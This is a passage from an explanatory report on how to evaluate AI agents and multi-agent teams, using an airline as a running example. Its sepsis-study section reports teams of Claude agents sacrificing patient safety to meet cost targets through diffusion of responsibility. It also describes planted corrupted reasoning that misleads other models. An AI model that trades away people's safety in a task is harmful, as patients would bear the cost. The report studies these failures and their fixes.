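| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams could do much useful reasoning. At 1,000 the single agent did better, and at 10,000 the difference almost disappeared. The limit didn't count the tokens team members read in one another's messages, which favoured the teams. Actual use could also differ under the same limit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000, a pipeline wrote about twice as much reasoning as the single agent.

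Tran and Kiela explain the result with information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M a message written from C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has C could write M and then do whatever the recipient of M would do, so the best possible decision from C is at least as good as the best possible decision from M.

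The theorem is sound, but it assumes an ideal reader and a team with no information beyond C. If three workers open different web pages, their messages can contain facts that a single agent had no time to find. Real models also use long or damaged inputs poorly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input tokens with random ones, a pipeline did clearly better than the single agent. When they only added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead, so a long history alone doesn't justify using a team.

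The most impressive results from teams of agents have been reported without a comparison to one agent on the same budget. For example, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that OpenAI used a large number of cooperating agents to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. For work that would take one agent years, the time saved may matter more than the tokens used. But *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* reports that although application-building teams used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight members, the total, which is what the developer pays for, kept rising as teams grew.

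### When nobody owns the result

A team of agents may finish a job but take less care over it than a single agent would. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent worked alone or a manager divided the work among eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Meeting the safety goal required treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

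The teams usually gave up more safety than the single agent did to save money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was 35 to 36 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. The gap isn't always larger for stronger models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

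Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent does its own part and leaves the whole to others. A language model read the logs and recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, the single agent led by an average of 24.1 points, but by only 3.9 after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. This is an association, and the model that labelled the logs knew how each run ended, which may have influenced its labels. The link was weaker in the recommender task.

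Experiments that change the team give better evidence. Adding a *safety lead*, a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to edit any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26.4 points. A written safety specification raised it by 15.2 points, and the two together raised it by 31.8. Only the combination worked reliably across the models. Having other agents review the work or telling every coder to feel responsible for the whole system didn't close the gap. To be much of a safeguard, a second agent evidently needs both the job of checking the finished product and the authority to change it.

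The study compares nine agents with one but doesn't hold their costs equal, so it provides little evidence about value for money. It does give the airline a good reason to test a team of agents separately, even if the same model has already passed its safety tests alone.

### One agent for each customer

Sometimes several agents interact because each works for a different person. For example, after a storm cancels a flight, 16 passengers' agents might compete for the remaining seats. Paliskara and colleagues studied 77 such situations. Either a single coordinator served everyone, or each user had their own agent, with or without a way to send messages.

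In one environment, researchers shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, separate agents that could talk to each other achieved 30%, and separate agents that could not achieved 7%. Larger teams often did less. As teams grew from four to sixteen members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

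Direct messages between agents didn't always help. In one test, agents had to book urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar and find new times for the patients they displaced. Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. The agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes, which may have been all the communication they needed.

In group orders and bookings, failures often came from timing. In at least 94% of the runs where an order went through, one user's request reached the agent that would place the order, but the message was in that agent's input when it acted in only 47% to 67% of those runs. When failed Opus 5 runs were rerun with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded. Rerunning the same cases unchanged rescued 45.5%, so some of the recoveries with checkout blocked can be put down to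 chance.

With Opus 5, better instructions raised the clinic team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3% with its original instructions, so these figures don't show that the team is better. A coordinator isn't always an option, since passengers may not want to share their plans with an agent that also serves strangers.

### Which member or message caused the failure?

A failed team leaves a long log and often no error message. The usual vocabulary for describing such failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes its data as 1,642 logs from seven team frameworks, with 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

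- The design may be wrong, for example if no agent has the job of asking for the customer's consent.
- Agents may misunderstand one another, as when the refund agent uses the price of a flight that the search agent has rejected.
- Checking may be missing or poor, so the team reports a refund that it never issued.

Three people independently labelled 15 of the logs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

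κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A language model labelled the full set. *Multi agent systems fail like organizations* reports that the model agreed with human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would give about 74% agreement, probably because most kinds of failure are absent from most logs. The labels are good enough for counting common failures across many runs, but less reliable for judging a single run.

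Some failures of multi-agent systems have little to do with teamwork. *MASLab* (2025) tested AgentVerse, a framework that recruits a team of agents for each problem, with a small Qwen model. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of AgentVerse's failures were format errors, such as an answer that the software couldn't read. A comparison that counts these errors against teamwork is partly measuring flaws in the software.

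A label also doesn't establish the cause. Suppose the coordinator forgets to mention that the customer paid by card, the refund agent issues a voucher without checking how the customer paid, and the checker approves the voucher. Any of the three could have prevented the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore collects several experts' judgements of each log, with their reasons, instead of assuming that one step is to blame.

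A branching run can test each explanation. The tester adds the payment method to the coordinator's message and runs many branches from there, alongside unchanged controls. Suppose 4 of 20 control branches succeed, compared with 17 of 20 with the corrected message, a gain of 65 percentage points. Telling the refund agent to look up the payment method instead might succeed in 16, a gain of 60 points. Each gain estimates what that repair would achieve. The gains can't be shares of the blame, because they add up to more than 100 points. The airline can choose the cheaper or more dependable repair.

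Testers can also plant a known mistake. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that does this to produce logs in which the source of the error is known, so that others can test automatic diagnosis on them. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, though. In one forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. This kind of failure can happen without an obvious error in any single message.

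### The comparison the airline should run

For ordinary flight changes, the airline should compare the team with two single-agent versions. One agent can spend the same money as the team on longer work or several drafts, and the other gets the team's role instructions as a checklist. If the agent with the checklist does as well as the team, the benefit came from the instructions rather than the extra agents. Every version should use the same model, tools and checks, and the airline should tune each with equal effort on tasks left out of the final test.

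The airline should then measure success at several budgets, because a team of agents may do worse than a single agent at $1 per request and better at $5. By the earlier estimates, detecting a five-point difference takes about 245 shared tasks with five runs per version at each budget. The airline should also record how long customers wait and how often each version breaks a rule. The evidence so far favours the single agent for this job, whose steps mostly depend on one another.

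Rebooking everyone after a storm suits a team much better, because workers can search different routes at once. The airline should compare one agent serving all the passengers with a team in which workers search and a coordinator assigns the seats, at the same total cost and with the same seats available. It should score each by the number of passengers who get an acceptable flight. It should test days with 10, 50 and 200 stranded passengers, because a team that helps with 200 may waste money with 10.

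## Do strengths and skills carry over to other tasks, models and harnesses?

A team of agents may waste money on ordinary flight changes and still be the best way to rebook passengers after a storm. The airline therefore needs to know what an agent is good at as well as how often it succeeds. Two agents with the same average can have opposite strengths:

| Type of request | First agent | Second agent |
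|---|---|---|
| Finding a flight that meets unusual conditions | 90% | 50% |
| Working out a refund | 50% | 90% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

If the airline can tell searches from refunds, it can send each request to the agent that handles that type better and expect 90% success. If it can use only one agent, the choice depends on its mix of requests. With four searches for every refund, the first agent would succeed 82% of the time and the second 58%.

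Measuring an agent's profile takes more tasks than measuring its average. With 25 tasks of each type and one run per task, the rates in the table have standard errors of 6 to 10 percentage points, which are small enough to establish a 40-point gap but not a 10-point one. Comparing two agents on many types of request also makes false positives more likely, as does comparing many pairs of agents.

### Finding the item and finishing the job

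An agent can also be good at one stage of a task and bad at another. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) separates the stages using 1,800 tasks on ten imitation websites built for the study. Each site's software translates clicks and keystrokes into meaningful actions, such as opening a product's page, so nobody has to label the runs by hand. Each task has exactly one right item. Many have decoys that look the same as the right item in the search results and differ only on their own pages, for example by listing a different seller.

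Exploration succeeds if the last item page that the agent opens before its first final action, such as adding something to the cart, is the right one. The execution rate is the share of those runs that end in success. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly the overall success rate. Three small agents had these results:

| Agent | Success | Exploration | Execution | Screen actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
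| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |

UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl, but GUI-Owl more often finished the task once it had found the item. Chung and colleagues emphasise this difference, but the main weakness of all three agents is that they fail to find the item in more than half of the tasks. Matching GUI-Owl's execution rate would raise UI-TARS's success rate by only about two points, whereas always finding the right item would raise it to about 74%, assuming its execution rate stayed the same.

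The two strongest agents were Anthropic's, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded on 85.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI's, running GPT-5.4, which succeeded on 82.7%. On a question-and-answer site, Anthropic's agent scored 30 points higher than OpenAI's on "navigate" and 6.7 points lower on "inspect". These two scores measure how often an agent used types of action that appear in the shortest solution, not how well it used them. An agent that took another valid route would therefore lose credit, as it would in step matching.

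Chung and colleagues get better evidence by comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task and finding the last state the two shared. The most common mistake in failed runs after that state was opening the wrong item's page. A developer can use that finding, for instance, to train the agent to compare more details in the search results before opening a page.

### One ability or several

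Item response theory, which testing organisations have used for exams such as the SAT, puts agents and tasks on a common scale. In its simplest form, the probability that an agent passes a task is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the agent passes half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it passes 73% of the time, and if it is two units below, 12%. The tester starts from a table of which agents passed which tasks and looks for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most likely.

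A single ability can't reproduce the airline's two agents. Their averages are equal, so they would have the same θ and therefore the same chance on every task. The extended formula gives each agent several abilities:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

The weights a₁ and a₂ describe how much the task depends on each ability. Suppose the first agent has a search ability of 2.2 and a refund ability of 0, and the second agent has the reverse. On a pure search task with b = 0, the first agent passes 90% of the time and the second 50%, as in the table. On a task where both weights are 0.5, each agent passes 75% of the time.

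That last figure assumes that a strength can make up for a weakness. It can't in a flight change that needs both a correct search and a correct refund, so 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% would be a better estimate. A tester should choose between adding abilities and multiplying probabilities based on whether one ability can make up for another in the task.

The number of abilities must be estimated from data, and familiar categories such as planning may be too broad. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applies item response theory to a set of planning problems and reports evidence for two distinct planning abilities.

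### Predicting results that nobody has measured

A new task has no record of passes and failures, so the tester has to estimate its difficulty in another way. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, do this for programming tasks. A language model rates each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, and a second model turns the text into a list of numbers. A linear formula, fitted on tasks with known difficulty, converts both into an estimate of b. They also split an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the harness:

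P = σ(θ_model + θ_harness − b)

This formula can predict how well a model will do in a harness it hasn't been tried in, provided that the model and the harness have each appeared in some other agent.

They measure accuracy by AUC. As with the discrimination score in the reliability tests, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The simple guess in the table is an average, such as the agent's success rate on other tasks. The ceiling comes from the same kind of model, trained on data that includes the results it predicts.

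| What is new | Benchmark | Simple guess | Prediction | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Pairing of model and harness | SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Pairing of model and harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO (making programs faster) | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

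Predictions for new pairings of model and harness come close to the method's ceiling, but predictions for a new benchmark fall far short of it. Some of the accuracy on pairings comes from knowing which tasks are hard, since predicting from other agents' average results already scores about 0.85. The ceiling is also calculated with one overall ability per agent, so coming close to it doesn't rule out agents having different strengths on different tasks. It also doesn't show that a harness helps every model equally, and Ge and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail as companies train models for particular harnesses. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses a more direct design, varying the model and the harness independently on a fixed set of tasks.

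The wording of a task reveals only part of its difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, a language model's difficulty ratings had an AUC of 0.79 when the model saw only the problem report and 0.85 when it also saw the code, the tests and the reference solution. The airline could use this method on its draft tasks because it writes the correct outcomes anyway.

Ge and colleagues also use the predictions to shorten a test. They start from the predicted ability of a new pairing, then pick each task so that the agent's chance of passing seems as close as possible to 50%, because that result is the most informative. Before any task, the estimate was off by an average of 0.79 units, enough to turn a true 50% chance into a predicted 69%. Random testing needed about ten tasks to match that accuracy, but after about 40 tasks the starting estimate no longer made much difference. The starting estimate can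 therefore save money in a quick first check, but adds little to a longer test.

### Time horizons: a profile by length of task

The difficulty of a task can also come from outside the test results. Ge and colleagues cite research that found difficulty rising in a straight line with the logarithm of the time that people need. METR's *time horizon* relies on a similar relationship. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the method in three steps. Researchers time human experts on each task, estimate how an agent's chance of success depends on that time, and find the task length at which the chance is 50%. With a logistic curve,

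P(t) = σ(β · ln(h/t))

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Two agents with equal horizons, for example eight hours, can still have different profiles. An agent with β = 1 would pass 89% of one-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks, while an agent with β = 0.5 would pass 74% and 26%. The first is better for short jobs and the second for long ones. The 80% horizon shows part of this difference, since it is two hours for the first agent and half an hour for the second.

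An agent's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

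The harder tasks were overdue because, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on the old tasks, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old set had few very long tasks, and researchers had often guessed how long those tasks took people instead of measuring it.

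The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Such an error hardly affects the doubling time because it multiplies early and late horizons by the same factor. It would affect the doubling time if METR had hired people with more skill for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

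A long time horizon on checkable tasks doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although the comparison is rough because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores.

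The time a person needs for a flight change is also a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. A clerk might need ten minutes, and with β = 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon should pass 99% of ten-minute tasks. But the most accurate agent in the reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues failed about a fifth of its airline requests and research questions. A policy with many exceptions can make a short task hard, so the airline should measure success for each type of request rather than infer it from a horizon on software tasks.

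### Reusing another model's reasoning

A strength is more useful if one agent can pass it on to another. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) tests this with written reasoning. A "thinker" model writes out its reasoning on a question, and an "executor" model is given that reasoning and answers the same question. The study used four thinkers, ten small executors and five benchmarks of school mathematics, science, logic and common sense.

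*Reusability* considers only the questions that the thinker gets right. If the executor would get such a question wrong alone, it receives the thinker's reasoning, and the question counts as "helped" if its answer becomes right. If the executor would get it right alone, it receives a version that the thinker has deliberately corrupted, and the question counts as "harmed" if its answer becomes wrong. Then

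reusability = 100 × (helped + harmed) / questions the thinker got right

*Verifiability* is the percentage of all questions on which the executor reaches the thinker's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Neither reusability nor verifiability directly measures quality. Suppose the executor gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and good reasoning corrects 30 of its errors. If corrupted reasoning also misleads it on 30 questions, the two add up to a reusability of 60. If the executor spots every corruption, reusability is only 30, although the airline would much prefer that executor. Aggarwal and colleagues accept that reusability measures persuasiveness. High verifiability can also mean that the executor copied a wrong answer.

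On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, reusability ranked the thinkers in exactly the opposite order to accuracy:

| Thinker | Accuracy | Reusability | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 34 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 | 93 | 39 | 79 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90 | 44 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 | 82 | 65 | 72 |

Across the five benchmarks, accuracy had an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of −0.53 with reusability and 0.20 with verifiability. With only four thinkers, a complete reversal of the ranking happens by chance one time in 24, so the exact correlations mean little. A safer conclusion is that accuracy alone doesn't show how a model's reasoning will affect another model.

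In a later version of the paper, Aggarwal and colleagues score help and harm separately, using the same kind of questions and seven larger readers. On average, sound reasoning corrected 64% to 74% of the readers' errors, depending on the benchmark, and corrupted reasoning made them change 28% to 49% of their right answers to wrong ones. The gain depended mostly on the reader, and the harm mostly on the thinker. DeepSeek-R1 did the least harm because it often refused to write corrupted reasoning. These refusals may also have lowered its reusability score, although the other three thinkers are still in reverse order on SVAMP.

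Larger models weren't necessarily harder to mislead, as Llama 3.1 70B was misled more easily than the much smaller Phi-4 14B on every benchmark. These results come from single questions with errors planted on instruction. In longer tasks, inherited reasoning can help or hurt. When Ganz and colleagues switched models, for example, deleting the weaker model's history helped the stronger one.

### Adding a skill

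A *skill* is a package of instructions, often with scripts or reference material, that an agent can load for a certain kind of work. The airline could write one on rebooking and refunds. To measure its value, a tester runs the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, with and without the skill, and subtracts the success rate without it from the success rate with it.

*SkillsBench* is a set of tasks that come with suitable skills and programs that check the results. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites SkillsBench results showing that skills people selected raised task completion by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the models wrote for themselves gave no measurable benefit.

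Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, tested whether such gains carry over to other agents. They ran 87 SkillsBench tasks, with their 232 skills, on three models in three harnesses, three times in each condition. The table gives success rates without and with the skills:

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.1% → 54.0% | 30.7% → 47.9% | 24.1% → 43.7% |
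| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% → 44.4% | 35.6% → 50.2% | 36.4% → 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% → 6.9% | 3.4% → 17.2% | 13.4% → 24.5% |

All nine combinations improved, which is good evidence that these skills aren't tied to one model or harness. Cheng and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 gained more percentage points than Qwen in every harness, but percentage points are hard to gain when nearly every run fails. Measured by the odds of success (passes per failure), Qwen gained more in two of the three harnesses. In Codex, for example, Qwen's odds roughly tripled, while GPT-5.5's rose by a factor of 1.6.

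On 32 of the 87 tasks (37%), the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of these reversals must be due to chance. If a skill did nothing and every combination passed a task half the time, comparing three runs with the skill to three without it would show a gain about a third of the time and a loss equally often. Nine combinations would then nearly always include both. Repeating the no-skill runs would show how many reversals to expect by chance.

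The logs show that some of the harm was real, though. The skills for an exam-scheduling task recommended integer programming, an exact mathematical method. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skills, at least one of them using a simpler trial-and-error search, but ran out of time in all three runs with them, once after spending its time repairing the recommended program. GPT-5.5 passed every run with the same skills, once by abandoning integer programming when that failed. Skills would probably carry over better to weaker models if they marked which steps are optional.

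SkillsBench's skills come with their tasks, so they say little about finding a skill that somebody wrote for another purpose. Cheng and colleagues tested this too. For 23 tasks, they searched 37,596 public skills and had a language model rank the most relevant ones. They also re-ranked the top five by how many of the task's steps each skill covered. These are the passes in 69 runs:

| Agent | No skill | Most relevant public skill | Public skill covering most steps | Skill supplied with the task |
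|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 25 | 29 | 32 | 34 |
| DeepSeek in OpenClaw | 20 | 28 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen in OpenCode | 12 | 10 | 14 | 13 |

A skill can be relevant to a task and still leave out most of its steps. For a task on cleaning up laboratory results, the top-ranked skill converted medical units but required the data's original units as input, and identifying those units was part of the task. Ranking skills by the steps they cover is therefore sensible, but the evidence for it is only three or four extra passes per agent, and Cheng and colleagues devised the method after seeing the results of ranking by relevance.

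### Tests written from the skill itself

Few skills come with a benchmark. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) had agents read a skill, work out what software it needs, and write tasks with hidden marking schemes. Other agents then discarded tasks that were broken or gave away the answers. The method can produce thousands of tasks, and the researchers made about 1,000 from roughly 500 skills and ran 19 models on them. They work for Tessl, a company with its own skill registry.

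One marking scheme covers goal completion and the other covers whether the agent followed the skill's instructions, each out of 100. The average of the two scores rose for every model, by 5.5 to 22.1 points. Most of the gain was in the instruction-following score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, rose from 49.0 to 85.9 on following instructions and from 89.8 to 97.0 on goal completion.

Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the design favours runs with a skill, because an agent without it can't know which conventions the marker will look for. If the airline's skill requires refunds to be quoted before departure times, an agent that has never seen this rule will often lose the point even when the customer gets the right flight and refund. The difference in scores is still worth measuring if the airline cares about its conventions, but it shouldn't be read as a rise in ability.

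The goal-completion scores are more useful for choosing a model. GPT-5.4 nano with a skill scored 93.4 at an average cost of $0.08 per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 without one scored 93.3 at $2.66. Nearly all the stronger models scored close to the maximum, so harder tasks might separate them again. Skills that gave an exact procedure, such as those for editing media files, raised instruction-following more than skills that listed general principles, such as those for software testing.

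Sonnet 4.6 graded all the work, including its own, and its own measured gain was the largest. This may be a coincidence, but a second judge would help to settle it. The agents were also told that a relevant skill was available. In normal use they would have to notice this themselves, so the gains would probably be smaller.

### Reusing stored experience

An agent can also build up a store of methods from its own runs. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Pro*, have a language model write short skills from past runs, each with a condition for starting, a list of steps and a condition for stopping. The system keeps those that seem to raise the score and deletes the rest. To measure reuse, they calculate

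reuse rate = stored items used at least once in the test / all stored items

The in-domain rate is measured on the same kind of task, the cross-task rate on different tasks, and the cross-agent rate with other models. On Mastermind, a code-guessing game, Skill-Pro's in-domain rate was 0.93. Its cross-task rates were 0.83 and 0.90 on two harder versions of the game, and its cross-agent rates were 0.85 and 0.88 with two other models. A system that stores whole past runs had an in-domain rate of 0.35.

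The reuse rate strongly favours small stores, since a system could reach a perfect rate by deleting all but its most popular skill. Skill-Pro kept 816 tokens at about 102 per skill, or eight skills, and used about seven of them. The other system used about 15 of its roughly 44 stored past runs, which is a lower rate but twice as many items.

Using stored items doesn't necessarily improve an agent's score either. On the hardest version of Mastermind, a system called G-Memory used only 9% of its stored items but scored 0.356, compared with 0.333 for Skill-Pro and 0.272 for an agent without memory. The system that stores whole runs used 47% of its items in the same game but scored 0.241, below the agent without memory.

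Scores are a better test of whether skills learned with one model help another. Mi and colleagues learned the Mastermind skills with Gemma 2 9B and gave them to three other models. Average scores rose from 0.497 to 0.615 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.414 to 0.444 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.613 to 0.647 for Llama 3.3 70B. Each setting had 50 games and, given the reported spread, only Qwen's gain is clearly larger than chance would produce.

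### How reusable are public skills?

Zhang and colleagues examined 138,133 public skill files from 20,556 code repositories and found at least one defect in 91.8% of the files. That figure depends on their detector, which applies 31 fixed rules, mostly about wording and layout, and counts a file as defective if it breaks any one of them. The average file broke 2.5 rules, about 8% of the total. If each rule independently caught 8% of files, about 92% of files would break at least one.

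The defects also vary in importance. The detector flags stored passwords, dangerous commands and files that don't say when an agent should use the skill (52.3%), but it also flags files whose heading repeats the skill's name (44.3%). The total share of files flagged stayed between 88.8% and 94.6% under stricter or looser length limits, so it depends little on the exact limits, but it doesn't show that nine in ten skills would fail in use.

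Zhang and colleagues tested whether a simple word search finds a skill more easily when its description follows the rules. With queries based on the skill's own metadata, the search ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time if the description followed the rules and 82.6% if it didn't. With queries based only on the file's name and location, the rates were 26.7% and 24.3%. Agents usually choose skills with a language model, which may handle a poor description better than a word search does. None of these tests measured whether a defective skill makes an agent fail its task.

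### Other agents or other work

These studies show transfer between agents much more clearly than transfer between kinds of work. A good skill usually helps several models in several harnesses with the tasks it was written for. But predictions of success get much worse on an unfamiliar benchmark, and public skills written for other purposes gave mixed results. Skill-Pro's harder Mastermind tasks were versions of the same game, so they don't test transfer to a different kind of work.

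To test whether a skill transfers to other work, the airline could write one from its flight-change runs and give it to agents handling baggage claims, which also involve a policy, a payment and the customer's consent. Other runs would have no skill, or an unrelated one of the same length in case extra text alone changes the result. The test should include at least two models in two harnesses, and each agent should decide for itself whether to load the skill. If success on baggage claims rises only with the flight-change skill, the agents have probably learned something general from it, such as checking the policy before promising money. If success doesn't rise, the skill may still be good for flight changes, but the airline will need to write another for baggage claims.
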